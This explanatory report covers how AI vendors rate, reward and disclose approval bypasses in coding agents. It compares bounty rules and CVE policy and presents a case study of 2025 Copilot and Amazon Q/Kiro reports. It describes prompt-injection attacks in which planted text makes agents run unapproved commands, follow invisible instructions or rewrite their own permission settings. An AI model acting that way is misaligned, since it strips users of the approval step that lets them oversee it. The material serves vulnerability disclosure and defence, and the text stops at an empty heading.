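# How AI vendors rate, pay for and disclose approval bypasses in coding agents

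## How a vulnerability report is judged, paid for and published

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor, are AI programs that read a code project, edit its files and run commands on a developer's machine or build server. A bad command can delete work or leak passwords, so these products normally ask a person before they run a command or change a sensitive file. An approval bypass is a flaw that lets an agent act without the human approval its settings require, or with approval given on the basis of false information. Researchers reported many such flaws to vendors in 2025 and 2026. Some vendors paid for the reports, some published a warning, and some closed the reports with a label meaning that they would take no action.

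### The approval step

Claude Code offers the usual range of approval settings. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A looser mode lets the agent edit files in the working folder without asking, but the program still asks before most other commands. The loosest mode skips nearly all checks. Users can also write an allowlist of commands the agent may run without asking, and rules that require approval for a command or block it outright. Anthropic says the program enforces these rules, not the model, so they still apply if the model has been persuaded to do something harmful.

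In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to come from "hostile content Claude read". Recent versions use auto mode by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so many users now see few approval prompts. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". Automated runs, where nobody is present to answer prompts, start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or program set up in advance approves it.

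Workspace trust is a broader kind of approval. The user states once that a project folder is safe, and the agent then loads the folder's settings, which a stranger may have written. Claude Code does not let a project's settings file start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips checks, but the file can still select the looser editing mode.

Approval bypasses matter because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads, such as a web page, a bug report or the documentation of a code library. The person who plants them needs no access to the developer's computer. A language model receives the user's request and the planted text as one stream of words and cannot reliably tell them apart. The approval question gives the user a chance to notice that the agent is about to do something they didn't ask for. Without it, text planted in a public project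 can cause the agent to run a command on a developer's computer.

### Submission and triage

A researcher might find that a coding agent, after reading a planted file, runs one kind of command without asking for approval. She writes down the steps and the version number, then looks for the vendor's reporting channel. This may be a bug bounty programme, which pays for accepted reports, or a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), which need not pay. Many vendors run theirs on a commercial platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

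CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK suggest that vendors reply to a report within two or three business days (*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, 2026). They also want vendors to keep reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them. If the vendor doesn't reply, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, such as CISA or another national response team.

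Triage is the vendor's first assessment of whether a report is valid, how severe it is and who must fix it. On HackerOne, the platform's own staff often make the first check, and the vendor's team can then change both the verdict and the severity. GitLab, which hosts code, tells its engineers in its public runbook, *HackerOne Process*, to "trust but verify" the platform's work. They set aside reports that are out of scope, features, informative or duplicates, and score the rest. Our researcher's report could well be judged a feature, depending largely on the vendor's threat model, which states the attackers and situations the product is meant to resist. If that model assumes the user has already checked the project folder, it doesn't cover an attack from inside the folder.

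The verdict on a report is a label. HackerOne's *Report States* lists the first four labels below and how each affects a reporter's standing. Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, uses the next two in its public list of reports.

| Label | Meaning | Effect on the reporter's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved | The vendor has fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Informative | Valid information that requires no action | None |
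| Duplicate | The vendor already knew of the issue, or one fix covers several reports | Varies |
| Not Applicable | No reproducible issue and no demonstrated security impact | −5 |
| Working as Intended | The vendor regards the behaviour as part of the design | – |
| Won't Fix | The vendor will not issue a patch | – |
| P5 | Bugcrowd's lowest priority, for reports the vendor will not handle as a security flaw | – |

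Vendors label a report "Informative" when it falls outside their rules or describes an issue they have already listed as known. HackerOne adds that the label often implies accepted risk, meaning that the vendor agrees the behaviour exists but has chosen not to fix it. A vendor can still downgrade a report to Informative after it has been labelled "Triaged", which means that someone has validated it and passed it on for repair.

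A researcher who disagrees can ask the platform to mediate if her record of past reports is good enough. HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* describes a team of former security analysts who identify the points of disagreement and help the two sides settle them. HackerOne lets reporters contest severity ratings and bounty amounts, among other things.

### Severity and payment

If the report passes triage, the vendor's engineers rate the flaw's severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a flaw's properties into a score from 0 to 10. CISA advises vendors not to assume that customers have followed the recommended hardening steps. A vendor makes that assumption if it lowers the rating of an approval bypass because careful users run the agent in an isolated environment.

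Staff decide the bounty separately, using the programme's own scope rules and reward table, and the reward may not match the displayed severity. GitHub explains in its bounty FAQ that the two can differ partly because its staff do not always update HackerOne. CISA and its partners ask vendors only to consider paying bounties.

A third decision is whether to assign a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track a vulnerability. This is separate from severity, which measures how bad the flaw is, and payment, which depends on what the programme covers. A CVE gives outsiders a shared name for a flaw they may have to act on, so a vendor can pay well for a flaw on its own servers and fix it there without assigning one. A report through an unpaid VDP can also lead to a CVE, even though the reporter receives only thanks.

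### The fix and the 90-day deadline

The vendor writes the fix and decides when to ship it. CISA recommends that the vendor let the researcher check the fix before it ships, and that it search the product for similar flaws. The researcher can put pressure on the vendor by setting a deadline after which she will publish the flaw. The usual deadline is 90 days, and its best-known source is the policy of Google Project Zero (2019). The team publishes the technical details at day 90 if no fix has reached users by then. If one has, the team publishes them 30 days after the fix. A vendor may get 14 more days if it commits to shipping the fix within that time. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days.

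Before adopting deadlines, Google Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Under the deadlines, vendors fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 issues the team counted between February 2015, when extensions began, and July 2025 within 90 days, and another 238 within the extension. In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, without giving the details (Willis, 2025). The deadline is still 90 days. The team reported flaws to Apple on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

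None of this binds anyone else. Project Zero encourages other researchers to set deadlines, and CISA tells vendors to state a time frame but doesn't specify how long it should be. A bounty platform may also impose its own terms. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a researcher may not disclose a report if the vendor rejects the disclosure request. If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher may publish after 180 days of regular reminders, unless the programme's policy forbids it. Resolved reports become public sooner, by default within 30 days of an unanswered request. This default doesn't apply to reports closed as Informative.

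When a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not fix a flaw, the team publishes at once because it reasons that a report the vendor does not treat as a vulnerability needs no secrecy. But on HackerOne, a vendor that rejects a report can also reject its publication.

### What qualifies for a CVE

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers. For a commercial product, it is often the vendor. The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on August 25, 2026. They replaced version 4.1.0 (2025), which had been in force since May 14, 2025 and covered most of the period in which researchers were reporting approval bypasses.

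The CVE Program's two-part definition of a vulnerability covers "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited" to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An approval bypass fits the second part rather well, because a setting that requires the agent to ask before each command looks like an explicit policy.

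A CNA should assign an identifier when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is within its scope, and it knows the flaw is public or expects it to become public. This applies whether or not a fix exists. The CNA must not refuse solely because the product is AI, and if it cannot decide after an honest effort, it should favor assigning an identifier. The rulebook defines "must" as mandatory and "should" as recommended, so the main rule on assigning identifiers is only a recommendation and leaves vendors considerable discretion.

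Two other provisions give vendors arguments for not counting a bypass as a vulnerability. First, CNAs should not treat well-documented, non-default changes made by an authorised user as vulnerabilities. A vendor can cite this when an attack depends on a user having widened the allowlist or turned off approval prompts. Second, CNAs should not count the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection", unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This plausibly covers a classifier like the one in auto mode, but is harder to apply to a fixed rule that fails to block the command it names. However, CNAs should treat default settings with surprising or poorly documented security behaviour as vulnerabilities.

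### When the vendor declines to assign one

The vendor's CNA first decides whether to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the case goes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

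When a flaw is not yet public and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a formal dispute. If the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but declines to assign it a CVE identifier, a requester that is a CNA with suitable scope can assign one without a dispute or ask a CNA of last resort to do so.

MITRE, the US non-profit that also serves as the CVE Program's secretariat, runs one such body. It says such disputes are common with vendors that use a "bug bar", which means they assign CVE numbers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. Once a vendor has refused to assign a number, the case joins the same queue as every other request. MITRE publishes records only for flaws that are already public, so a researcher whose platform forbids publication can be unable to use this route too. A rule added in August 2026 may help. Vendors must now offer a way to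 request a CVE without terms that restrict its assignment and publication, or they lose their right to decide first.

Disputes over CVEs can be decided for or against the vendor. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, described one in *a CVE dispute* (2026). His team fixed a faulty certificate check in December 2025 but refused to assign it a CVE because an attack would have required a long series of unlikely conditions. The reporter's appeal reached the team on February 10, 2026. MITRE asked for the team's reasons three times and upheld the refusal 134 days later. In another case, recorded in minutes of the CVE Board, a second CNA took up a researcher's complaint against a vendor and published the CVE record itself.

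### The advisory, and why users need the number

The last step is the security advisory, the vendor's public notice of the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. A vendor that acts as its own CNA must publish this information where anyone can read it without logging in. It must also file the full CVE record within 72 hours of making the CVE public.

CERT/CC's *Public Awareness*, a guide from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the US National Vulnerability Database takes in new CVEs, many scanning tools draw on that database, and administrators use the scan results to decide what to patch. If a company's policy is to patch severe CVEs within a set number of days, that deadline doesn't apply to a vulnerability without a CVE.

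A silent fix is a security change shipped without an advisory or a CVE. CERT/CC uses the term more narrowly, for a fix whose release notes don't mention the flaw, and warns that users are far less likely to install such fixes. CISA and its partners tell vendors to avoid them.

Stenberg makes the best case for restraint in issuing CVEs. He argues that, with around thirty billion copies of curl installed, every CVE creates work for security teams all over the world, and one for a purely theoretical problem wastes their time. But an extra CVE for a coding agent that updates itself creates little work for most users, who may have the fix before they hear of the flaw. A silent fix disadvantages those who stay on an old version, such as a company that has frozen the agent on its build servers until someone gives it a reason to upgrade.

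## What the six vendors' reporting rules cover and pay

Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each judge approval bypasses under their own rules. All except Cursor publish those rules in some detail, and those five each issued a new or revised version in 2025 or 2026. The date of a report can therefore affect its outcome. Anthropic, for instance, judges a flaw under the policy in force when the researcher disclosed it. The larger companies also run several programmes at once, and it isn't always clear which of them, if any, covers a coding agent.

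### Microsoft and GitHub

Microsoft's published severity table for flaws in AI systems puts prompt injection in a category called inference manipulation, in which an attacker changes a model's response to a request without changing the model itself. The rating depends on the harm and on how much the victim has to do. If planted text lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions in that user's name, Microsoft rates the flaw Critical when the attack needs no action from the victim and Important when it needs some, such as a click.

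Microsoft would probably rate most approval bypasses in coding agents as Important, because someone has to open a hostile project or ask the agent to read it. But the table has no entry for approval prompts, and Microsoft's staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit.

Payment follows a different table. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on April 7, 2026, offers $250 to $30,000, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. An approval bypass might fit any of four types, with these maximum awards:

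| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

If planted text causes an agent to run an attacker's code, a researcher could report the flaw to Microsoft as code injection or as inference manipulation. The maximum award for code injection is almost four times as high for a Critical flaw and five times as high for an Important one. Even a low-quality report of a Critical code injection earns $10,000, more than the best report of a Critical inference manipulation. When a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest, so it helps to show that the attacker's code ran and not just that the model followed the planted text.

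However, this programme doesn't list any coding agent. It covers the Copilot assistant on the web, in Edge, in Windows, in the mobile app, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, the February 2025 post that introduced awards for Moderate flaws, calls these "Copilot consumer products". Even if the programme did cover coding agents, its exclusions could rule out payment for approval bypasses. Microsoft typically pays nothing for prompt injection that affects only the attacker, for flaws that depend on the user's configuration or actions, or for types of flaw it is already working on a broad way to prevent.

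GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs its own bounty programme and offers "$30,000 or more" for critical vulnerabilities. The programme's scope includes GitHub Copilot CLI, which runs in the developer's terminal, and the Copilot coding agent, which works in GitHub's automation service and proposes changes for a person to review. GitHub sends reports about Copilot Chat and inline suggestions in VS Code to Microsoft, which maintains those features.

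GitHub doesn't take reports about the VS Code version of Copilot, and Microsoft's Copilot programme doesn't list it. Microsoft says a report outside the programme's scope "may still qualify" under its Standard Award Policy, but the Copilot rules give no amount for such awards. A researcher who finds the same flaw in the terminal and editor versions of Copilot would have to report it to two teams, only one of which has a published rule for it.

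GitHub has the clearest written rule on paying for approval bypasses. It doesn't pay for reports that only show planted text can steer Copilot's output. A report may qualify if the text causes concrete harm. GitHub's examples include unauthorised actions "occurring without required user confirmation", which describes a bypass in which the agent never asks for approval.

A bypass has weaker support when the agent asks for approval but misdescribes what it is about to do. GitHub's clause "Changes you review and accept" holds users responsible for the outcome when Copilot describes a change and they accept it. To qualify, a researcher must show the change going through "without the confirmation that step normally requires". A researcher could reply that nobody accepted the harmful change if the approval prompt described a different one, and the clause doesn't settle that case. An earlier version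 of GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* had the same rule on prompt injection but not this clause.

GitHub treats code review as the main approval step for the agent in its automation service. Anyone with permission to assign issues in a project can direct the agent, and GitHub considers it normal for text in the project to influence the agent's work there. To be eligible, a report must show that the agent reached a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or that its changes entered a protected branch without the required review.

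*Raising the bar*, GitHub's blog post about the bounty programme, is stricter. It holds users responsible for prompt injection through content they "chose to feed to an AI tool", and it treats copying a project to one's own machine as an act of trust. GitHub still wants reports of ways around "an actual security control" that affect people who haven't actively trusted malicious content. A confirmation prompt is surely a security control, but a user whose agent read a hostile project did choose to open that project. GitHub's staff could therefore cite the Copilot rules to accept a report of a bypassed prompt, or the blog post to reject it. The post also introduced GitHub merchandise, instead of cash, as the reward for findings that have little security impact but still lead to a fix.

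### Google

Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws on October 6, 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explained that it took over AI issues from the company's Abuse programme. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature that Google would rather protect than remove. An agent's ability to run commands is easy to see as such a feature, so Google could have responded to a report filed in the summer of 2025 by looking for safeguards around the feature rather than a repair.

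Under Google's new programme, an issue counts as AI-related if interaction with a language model or similar system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An approval bypass that begins with planted text fits that definition, but an error in how a program checks commands against its allowlist might not, because a tester could reproduce it without the model.

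Press accounts disagree on whether the programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* puts it out of scope, along with alignment issues and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it as covered. Both can be right if Google pays for the harm an injection causes and not for the injection alone. SecurityWeek's list of covered attacks supports this reading, since it includes changing a victim's account or data and leaking sensitive information without the user's approval. Google wants content problems, such as jailbreaks, reported through each product's feedback function, which Kotsovinos and Flynn say records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need to retrain the model.

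Google's payments depend on the product's tier. Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications are flagship products. AI Studio and Jules, another of Google's coding agents, are in the standard tier, and most other AI features are in a third tier called "other". An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and $10,000 in the third. Bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can raise the top award to $30,000.

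Neither SecurityWeek nor TechRadar gives a tier for Gemini CLI or for Antigravity, Google's code editor built around AI agents. Jules is the closest comparison, so $15,000 before bonuses is a reasonable guess at Antigravity's maximum reward. The programme does cover Antigravity, since Google paid for a report about it under the AI categories (CSO Online, 2026). Google also links eligibility to the user's settings. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes a line from Google's list of known issues in which Google asks researchers to "please file a report" if the automatic running of terminal commands is off.

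It is less clear which Google programme covers Gemini CLI, because the tool is open source and Google has a separate reward programme for open-source software. The answer may depend on whether the model plays an essential part in the flaw. In an early-2025 version of the open-source rules, Google put every repository that it didn't assign to another tier in the standard tier, which pays significantly less than the flagship tier.

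### Amazon Web Services

AWS makes two coding agents, Amazon Q Developer and Kiro, and had no public bounty programme in 2025. According to *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Embrace the Red's researcher needed some time to work out where to report the flaw. He sent it on July 5, 2025, to an email address on the product's GitHub page. After some correspondence, AWS asked him to use its VDP on HackerOne. Amazon's AI products weren't in scope there, and adding them took a few more days.

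AWS now has a channel for such reports but still offers no cash reward. Its policy of July 23, 2025, offers only non-monetary rewards, such as store credit and merchandise, and a 2026 copy of AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* still directs researchers to the same VDP. CyberScoop reported, however, that Amazon had paid more than $55,000 for 30 validated AI-related vulnerabilities under its broader public programme, an average of about $1,800 each, and had started a programme around its Nova models. AWS directs researchers to Amazon's public programme only for retail services and devices.

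The July 2025 policy is unusually specific about when AWS assigns a CVE. The flaw must score at least 4.0 on CVSS and affect a publicly available product. Also, either customers must need to act on the flaw or assess its effect on them, or it must be already public or likely to become so. The last alternative is broad, because even if an agent updates itself and its users need to do nothing, a researcher who intends to publish can argue that the flaw will become public. The minimum score is the stricter test, and it is an example of the "bug bar" that MITRE names as a common cause of disputes.

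AWS also refuses to assign CVEs for "non-default configuration" or for changes made with valid credentials and proper authorisation. The CVE Program's rules limit a similar exclusion to well-documented changes, but AWS leaves out that condition. If a user allows one harmless-looking command and the agent then runs something more dangerous under that permission, AWS could argue that the user's setting caused the problem.

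The policy has no rule on prompt injection or approval prompts, but AWS has treated missing approval as a security problem. In a bulletin on Amazon Q Developer and Kiro, AWS (2025) told customers to upgrade so that certain commands would again require human confirmation.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's current bounty policy dates from May 7, 2026. The company closed its VDP to new reports that day but kept processing those it already had. The VDP policy, which Anthropic (2026) left on HackerOne under a closing notice, covered "internet-facing information systems, applications, or websites". This wording fits a website better than a program on a developer's laptop, and Claude Code wasn't mentioned. The policy excluded adversarial testing of models and problems with the content of prompts and responses. Anthropic promised researchers an acknowledgement within three business days but no payment.

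In the new policy, Anthropic says it is working on a broad fix for flaws that get around Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands. It still welcomes reports of such flaws, but "it is likely that reports will be closed as duplicates" if the planned fix would cover them. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and only one bounty for several flaws with the same cause. The first outsider to report a bypass can therefore receive nothing.

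A fair argument for this exclusion is that if one design weakness produces dozens of bypasses, paying for each would reward people for finding variations on a problem the company already knows about. Microsoft has a similar exclusion in its Copilot programme. But researchers can't see Anthropic's plans, so they can't check whether the fix would have covered the flaw. The policy also bars researchers from disclosing a flaw without written confirmation from Anthropic, and it sets no deadline for the company to give it.

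Anthropic is firmer about Claude Code's looser editing mode, called auto-accept-edits in its bounty policy. If other software on the machine runs files that the agent changed in this mode, Anthropic considers that "the responsibility of the user that enables auto-accept-edits mode" and not a vulnerability. This argument is strongest when the user chose the mode knowingly. But a trusted project's settings file can also select the mode, so the choice may come from whoever wrote the project. The policy doesn't address that case.

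The policy also doesn't address auto mode. Anthropic excludes "issues related to model content and responses", including jailbreaks, and could try to apply this exclusion when the auto-mode classifier wrongly lets a command through. A researcher could answer that the classifier is doing the job of the permission prompt. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name or include a reward table. The only sums it lists are two discretionary awards of $100 each, one for reports that lead Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation and one for flaws that a third party fixes with Anthropic's coordination. New features may also count for less at first, because Anthropic treats anything in beta or research preview as "non-core" for a month after its release.

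### OpenAI

OpenAI has two public programmes that could apply to Codex, its coding agent. The older Security Bug Bounty pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for AI risks that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It runs on Bugcrowd and largely follows the older programme's rules. SecurityWeek reported that the rules list Codex among the products researchers should examine. The newer programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues with clear suggestions for a fix, according to the extract of SecurityWeek's article in Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

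OpenAI's safety programme explicitly covers prompt injection by a third party. The planted text must take control of a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and the attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI needs a threshold of this kind because a model can respond differently to the same text on each run. But text that works only one time in five could still do a lot of damage in a popular code library that thousands of agents read.

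The success rate of an approval bypass depends on both the approval check and the model. An error in the check may occur every time the agent tries a certain command, but the model only sometimes follows the planted text and tries it. A researcher who reports the error in the check can demonstrate it reliably and has a good argument for the security programme. A report of the whole attack may end up in the safety programme, where the maximum reward is less than a thirteenth as high. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two. The March announcement says only that they do so according to "scope and ownership", and that flaws giving users access beyond their authorised permissions belong in the security programme. It doesn't mention approval prompts, sandboxes or trusted folders. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the safety programme, though it sometimes runs private campaigns on particular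 kinds of harm.

### Cursor

Cursor runs a private bounty programme on HackerOne, so its scope and rewards aren't public. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes how the security company was invited to the programme after its first report, sent by email, went unanswered because of a failure in Cursor's internal automation. Cursor's public instructions for reporting vulnerabilities have varied. Its 2025 documentation, *Agent Security*, told researchers to use its GitHub security page. ConductAtlas' *Vulnerability Disclosure and Incident Communication*, a record of Cursor's security practices, lists email as the channel, with an acknowledgement within five business days.

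Cursor gave its fullest public account of what it will pay for in July 2026, after Mindgard published a flaw that let a program planted in a project folder run as soon as a Windows user opened the folder. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), the company says it follows a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which projects, prompts, outside content, rules and tools to bring in. It says flaws that depend on malicious material already being there "generally fall outside the scope" of the bounty programme. Cursor gave the press the same explanation, quoted in The Stack's *Cursor says seven month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*.

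Read literally, Cursor's statement excludes nearly every approval bypass that starts with prompt injection, because planted text has no effect until the agent reads it. GitHub also refers to shared responsibility, but its Copilot rules make an exception for actions that skip a required confirmation. Cursor's statement has no such exception, although the word "generally" leaves the company room to accept some reports.

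Cursor points worried customers to workspace trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. But the company said in its 2025 documentation that the feature was off by default and that restricted mode "breaks AI and other features". It recommended a basic text editor for projects the user doesn't trust. Users have to trust an unfamiliar project before the agent can help with it, so workspace trust is a poor substitute for approving individual actions.

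Mindgard makes a similar objection in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*. It accepts that a vendor may limit its bounty programme as it likes, but argues that customers may still need a fix for a bug that is out of scope. It also argues that users can share responsibility only for decisions the software asks them to make, which seems right for any action that runs without a prompt. Cursor had ruled the report out of scope but still changed the product in August 2026 to stop the planted program from running, which supports the distinction between scope and safety.

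### The rules compared

The maximum awards below are a poor guide to what vendors will pay for an approval bypass. Microsoft's figure applies only to consumer products. Google reserves its highest awards for one tier, and neither press account places a coding agent in that tier.

| Vendor | Channel | Pays cash? | Published maximum | Prompt injection | When the user has opted in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
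| Microsoft (including Copilot Chat in VS Code) | Microsoft's own portal | Yes for consumer Copilot; possible for VS Code | $30,000 for consumer Copilot; no figure for VS Code in the Copilot rules | Critical or Important if it harms another user | Consumer programme typically excludes flaws based on user configuration or action |
| GitHub (Copilot CLI and coding agent) | GitHub's bounty programme on HackerOne | Yes | "$30,000 or more" for critical flaws | Eligible only with concrete harm, such as a skipped confirmation | Excludes changes the user reviewed and accepted |
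| Google | AI or open-source reward programme | Yes | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Excluded by itself; harmful effects can qualify | Asks for Antigravity reports if automatic execution is off |
| AWS | VDP on HackerOne | No | None | No written rule | No CVE for non-default configuration |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme on HackerOne since May 2026; VDP before that | Yes; the VDP promised none | None in the policy text | Not named; jailbreaks excluded | User is responsible for file changes in auto-accept-edits mode |
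| OpenAI | Separate security and safety programmes | Yes | $100,000 for security; $7,500 for safety | Covered by the safety programme if it works at least half the time | No wording in the March 2026 announcement |
| Cursor | Email or GitHub; private bounty programme on HackerOne | By invitation | Not public | Generally excluded if the malicious material is already in the workspace | User is responsible for the projects, prompts and tools they bring in |

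## GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q Developer, 2025: similar flaws, one CVE

In the summer of 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger sent reports to Microsoft and AWS, five days apart, showing that planted text could get each company's coding agent to run commands the developer hadn't approved. In *Amazon Q Developer*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, he judged the Amazon flaw's impact to be the same as the Copilot flaw's. Both companies fixed their products within weeks. Microsoft issued a CVE and rated its flaw Important, while AWS shipped its fix without an advisory and then declined to assign a CVE.

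### The reports and the fixes

On June 29, 2025, Rehberger reported to Microsoft that Copilot's agent in VS Code could edit a project's files without asking, so planted text could lead it to change its own settings and stop asking for approval altogether. According to his post, Microsoft reproduced the attack, asked follow-up questions and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and another researcher, Ari Marzuk, seems to have found it in parallel. Microsoft released the fix with its regular monthly security updates on August 12, 44 days after Rehberger's report. The post mentions no payment.

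Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-53773 on July 9 and published it on the day of the fix, according to the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). The only affected product listed there is Visual Studio 2022, in 17.14 versions before 17.14.12. Rehberger had demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different program. A scanner that relies on the record's product list would flag an old copy of Visual Studio but would not warn users who have an old copy of VS Code.

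In a post from November 27, 2025, collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page, Marzuk said he had got around the fix and that Microsoft had released another one under a new identifier, CVE-2025-64660.

Rehberger reported a flaw in Amazon Q Developer to AWS on July 4. The agent ran commands without approval only if they were categorized as "readonly", but one command in that category could also start other programs. In his demonstration, the developer only had to ask the agent to explain a source file with instructions planted in a comment. AWS fixed the flaw on July 17, 13 days after the report and in less than a third of the time Microsoft took.

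Rehberger says Amazon asked him to keep quiet for about four weeks so that it could assign a CVE and coordinate the announcement. It then told him there would be no CVE because the attack "first requires system compromise". He wrote that he didn't know what AWS meant by this and found it alarming that customers would not hear about such flaws.

Rehberger had two other open reports with AWS. On July 5, he had reported that Amazon Q followed instructions written in invisible characters. On July 15, the day AWS released its Kiro agent, he reported that planted text could make Kiro rewrite its own settings, as described in Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*. The report dates below come from Rehberger.

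| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix | CVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot: agent can change its own approval settings | June 29 | August 12 | 44 | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Amazon Q: commands run without approval | July 4 | July 17 | 13 | None |
| Amazon Q: agent follows invisible instructions | July 5 | August 8, as AWS told Rehberger | 34 | None |
| Kiro: agent can change its own approval settings | July 15 | August 1 (AWS) or by August 5 (Rehberger) | 17 or 21 | None |

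Kiro is a closer match for Copilot than Amazon Q is. In both Kiro and Copilot, the agent could write to the file that held its own permissions, so planted text could make it remove the approval step. A difference in mechanism therefore can't explain why Microsoft issued a CVE and AWS didn't. Rehberger thought flaws like Kiro's deserve at least a High rating on CVSS (7.0 to 8.9) and saw a case for Critical.

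### How Microsoft's 7.8 is calculated

A CVSS base score is calculated by formula from eight judgements about a flaw. Microsoft published its judgements for the Copilot flaw as a vector, a line of abbreviations such as AV:L for a local attack vector and UI:R for required user interaction. FIRST, the US non-profit that maintains CVSS, assigns a number to each judgement except scope, which determines which formula is used.

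| Judgement | Microsoft's choice | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV): where the attack comes from | Local | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity (AC): whether it works reliably | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR): access the attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI): whether another person must take part | Required | 0.62 |
| Scope (S): whether the harm crosses into a separately protected system | Unchanged | – |
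| Confidentiality (C): loss of secrecy | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I): loss of control over data | High | 0.56 |
| Availability (A): loss of use | High | 0.56 |

The last three values give the impact part of the score, and the first four give the exploitability part:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835

The sum is 7.708. CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the Copilot flaw scores 7.8, which is High on the CVSS scale. *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the example of 4.02 becoming 4.1. Microsoft rates the flaw Important using its own separate severity table.

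Two of these judgements are debatable for a coding agent. The table shows how the score changes if an analyst revises one or both and keeps the rest.

| Attack vector | User interaction | Exploitability | Sum with impact | Score | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | Required | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 | High |
| Local | None | 2.515 | 8.388 | 8.4 | High |
| Network | Required | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 | High |
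| Network | None | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 | Critical |

Small differences between CVSS scores don't mean much. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* that the CVSS maintainers sorted real flaws into severity levels by expert opinion, then hired mathematicians to fit an equation to the results. When Mell and colleagues compared the scores with the views of 12 experts, the scores differed from the nearest consistent ranking by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The 2-point gap between 7.8 and 9.8 is far larger than these differences.

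Microsoft also published three judgements about the situation at release, which lower the score to 6.8 (STAR Labs, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio*, 2025). The calculation is 7.8 × 0.91 × 0.95, rounded up, where 0.91 means that exploit code is "Unproven" and 0.95 reflects an official fix. The "Unproven" rating is odd, because Microsoft had reproduced Rehberger's attack itself. With the value for a proof of concept, 0.94, the score would be 7.0. The difference is again small, but it would move the flaw from Medium back to High.

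### Whether the user has to take part

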